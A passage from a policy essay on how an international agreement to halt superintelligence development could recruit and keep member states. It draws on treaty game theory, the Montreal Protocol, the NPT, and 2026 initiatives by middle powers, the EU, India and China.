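| 100 | 160 years | 5.6 years | 35 years |
| 1,000 | 16 years | 3.5 years | 14 years |
| 10,000 | 19 months | 17 months | 19 months |
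| 100,000 | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |

If algorithms keep improving at the usual pace, cutting a small holdout's chips to a third delays it by only one year, and cutting them from 1,000 to 16 delays it by less than four. An embargo on chips delays a holdout by decades only if research slows down too, which is why MIRI wants to restrict both. The slow pace in the last column is plausible for a small holdout, because it would have to make most of the discoveries itself once the leading companies stopped. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

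On these figures, states with 100,000 chips probably have to join first. They could match Astra in two months, so the agreement can't work without them. A state with 10,000 chips would need 19 months, and states with fewer would get there later, as better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed.

### Why states join, stay and leave

There is no world government to force a state to sign a treaty or prevent it from withdrawing. The economist Scott Barrett concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) that treaties therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it in its own interest to stay. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) he proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation this way, though depending on the problem that number can be lower than three or as high as 200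 or more.

For example, suppose each of ten states loses 10 points by holding back but gives every state, including itself, 3 points. If all ten hold back, each gets 30 − 10 = 20. If only four do, each of the four gets 12 − 10 = 2. None of the four will leave, because the other three would then get 9 − 10 = −1 by continuing, so they would stop too and everyone would get nothing.

With five members, each gets 15 − 10 = 5. But a member that leaves gets 12, because the other four still have reason to continue. The agreement therefore shrinks back to four, and the six states outside it do best.

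A halt on superintelligence could be easier to sustain than this. If one state building superintelligence would make everyone else's restraint useless, no capable state gains by leaving restraint to the others. Each is in the position of the four members above, whose departure would end the agreement. But this works only if every capable state believes in the danger. A government that doesn't would see holding back as a sacrifice with no benefit, and its refusal alone would be enough to make the halt fail.

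Many treaties therefore include a minimum-participation clause, which delays the treaty's obligations until enough states have ratified it, so that no state has to hold back alone. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice modelled why states that would like to free-ride still agree to such clauses, and found that the clause can hold a partial coalition together. An AI treaty could set its minimum as a share of the world's AI chips, since ratification by even a hundred states without data centres would achieve very little.

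### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used a clause of this kind. The treaty took effect in 1989, once at least 11 states accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals had ratified it. The number of participating countries grew from 24 in 1987 to every member of the UN, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

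Members restricted trade in the chemicals with outsiders. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market open to outsiders shrank as more countries joined, until staying out made little sense. In the ten-state example, if each member's trade restrictions take 2 points from an outsider, the tipping point comes at four members. With three members, an outsider gets 9 − 6 = 3 by staying out and 12 − 10 = 2 by joining, so it stays out. With four, it gets 12 − 8 = 4 by staying out and 15 − 10 = 5 by joining, so it joins. The sixth state has even more reason to join, and eventually all ten belong.

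Money also helped persuade countries to join. India planned to expand its production of the chemicals and at first refused. It joined in 1992, after richer countries had set up a fund to help poorer ones comply. Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, also credit an inclusive negotiation.

An AI agreement could copy the fund and the trade restrictions, but getting states to join would be harder. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that reasonable substitutes for the chemicals existed and that most countries expected to gain more than they paid. Existing AI models might be good enough for a hospital or a bank, but a government that wants AGI for military power has no substitute for it.

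Trade restrictions also hurt the states that impose them, and Barrett warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that severe restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The model in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* suggests rewarding the first states that join and punishing outsiders only once membership is large.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

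The NPT has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew and built them too. That is a good record for weapons whose use other states can deter, but it would be a terrible one for superintelligence if Scher and colleagues are right that a single failure could kill everyone.

A treaty has to give states reasons to join, remain and comply, a distinction that *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* takes from earlier work on climate agreements. The NPT has had trouble with all three. India never joined, North Korea withdrew, and the MIRI team cites Iran as a member that did not comply. The team calls North Korea and Iran good examples of how to deal with such states, but both cases are discouraging. Sanctions failed to stop North Korea, as the team admits, and Iran's opponents resorted to sabotage and, in June 2025,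 airstrikes.

Pressure worked better on South Korea and Taiwan, which both gave up secret nuclear weapons programmes during the Cold War because they relied on American protection. Most states with many AI chips depend heavily on the United States or China, so they might respond to pressure more like South Korea than North Korea.

A large state that stays out of an agreement can eventually escape the penalties, as India did. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier states responded by forming a group to restrict nuclear exports. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had still not signed the NPT, largely because the United States wanted India as a partner. A state that stayed out of an AI agreement might reasonably hope for a similar exemption.

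### What middle powers are asking for

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier AI. It had 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, shared reports of serious incidents, and possibly a UN institution that would bring governments together when AI passed certain levels of ability. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

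InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately did not ask for a slowdown, and that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, hopes Washington and Beijing will join later. Leaving out a slowdown makes the call easy to sign, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of support for a halt. Britain may still take a leading part. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised British leadership on a global AI agreement, and that AI will be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

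Other proposals are more about power than safety. ECFR, a European think tank, wants the EU to form a club with countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea to share the cost of developing frontier AI. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that India, France and Japan team up and threaten to switch suppliers if a superpower cuts them off. Either group could bargain for better terms in an agreement. But if the club built a frontier model, it would be another developer to persuade to stop.

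The boldest plan, from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, is for middle powers to form a coalition without waiting for the United States or China. Members would refuse to trade AI hardware and services with non-members, and would move towards a full embargo as those states' research became more dangerous. The agreement would take effect once its members had a fifth of world GDP and a fifth of world population. The EU and India together would just meet both thresholds. Without India, the EU and the other rich democracies would fall well short on population.

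Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, sees no way the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy. He is probably right about the near future. The US could also offer individual members a better deal for leaving, and many of them rely on it for defence. The plan would be more realistic if a serious accident had already turned American opinion against the race.

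### European law and Indian votes

The EU can put legal pressure on AI companies without a treaty. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the EU's rules on general-purpose AI up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and to make them withdraw models from the European market. For a company with $60 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine would be $1.8 billion. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that enforcing existing law would work sooner than a worldwide agreement, which would take years to negotiate.

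That argument is good for products on sale, but the law mostly covers models that companies put on the European market, so an American company could train AGI in Texas and keep it in-house. Europe has more leverage over training itself through its control of ASML, although Washington could retaliate by withholding the light sources.

India prefers flexible rules that adapt to local needs over strict, uniform international rules, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). It joined the Montreal Protocol once there was money for compliance, but it rejected the NPT because the treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons while forbidding everyone else to build them. An AI agreement that let American and Chinese companies keep the best models would look similar to India, so it would probably want guaranteed access to those models and a vote on the rules.

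### China's offers to developing countries

On 16 July 2026, 29 states, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. China promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Daily Sabah's *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (2026) cites a UN finding that 118 countries belonged to none of seven leading AI governance initiatives outside the UN, which left room for a new organisation. But WAICO had no budget mechanism or binding standards when it was founded.

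Xi also proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that China has given grants or loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. A free model that a poor country can run and modify is a much better offer than a promise of access that Washington might withdraw.

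Washington has its own group, Pax Silica, which coordinates supply chains for chips and minerals. Kazakhstan joined both. *US AI take‑sides draft fuels tech split, a futile geopolitical gamble*, a Global Times article citing Reuters, reported that the State Department then drafted a letter telling partners to choose, warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Reuters could not determine when Washington would send the letter or whether officials would change it first.

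This competition undermines MIRI's expectation that American and Chinese influence together would bring in nearly everyone else. In 2026 each power was offering chips, money or models to keep states away from the other, and a holdout can benefit from that rivalry. If the two powers agreed on a halt, they could quickly recruit members through their separate groups, but Beijing would have to stop publishing the improved models that make its offer attractive.

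### Deals over others' heads

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could amend the agreement for every member. Other members could suggest changes, but the two could ignore them. A university in Nairobi that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Governments that had no part in writing such rules might not work hard to enforce them.

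A defender of the draft can answer that the United States and China would give up the most, and that everyone else would be safer without having to stop a race they can't influence. Speed also matters if AGI is close. These are fair reasons to let two governments negotiate the first limits, but weak reasons to exclude the others permanently. The founders could promise elected seats after, say, three years, when the draft already calls for a review conference, though adding seats would slow decisions.

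Coercion is harder to defend. Scher and colleagues base the right to attack a holdout's data centres on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members would promise not to treat such strikes as aggression, but that promise would not bind a state that never signed. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike, and Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme.

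The best reply is that a holdout coerces others too. If its project could kill people in every country, it imposes that risk on them without their consent, and they can't undo the result. Clear evidence of this danger would justify severe measures. But governments disagree about how likely such a disaster is, and those ordering an attack would also have the most to lose from a new competitor.

Force is also a realistic threat against only some holdouts. Nobody could safely bomb data centres in Russia, India, Pakistan or France, because all four have nuclear weapons. France is the most important because it has the strongest AI developer outside the United States and China. If other countries halted development, that developer would have its best chance of taking the lead, so the founders would have to offer France something worth more than that chance.
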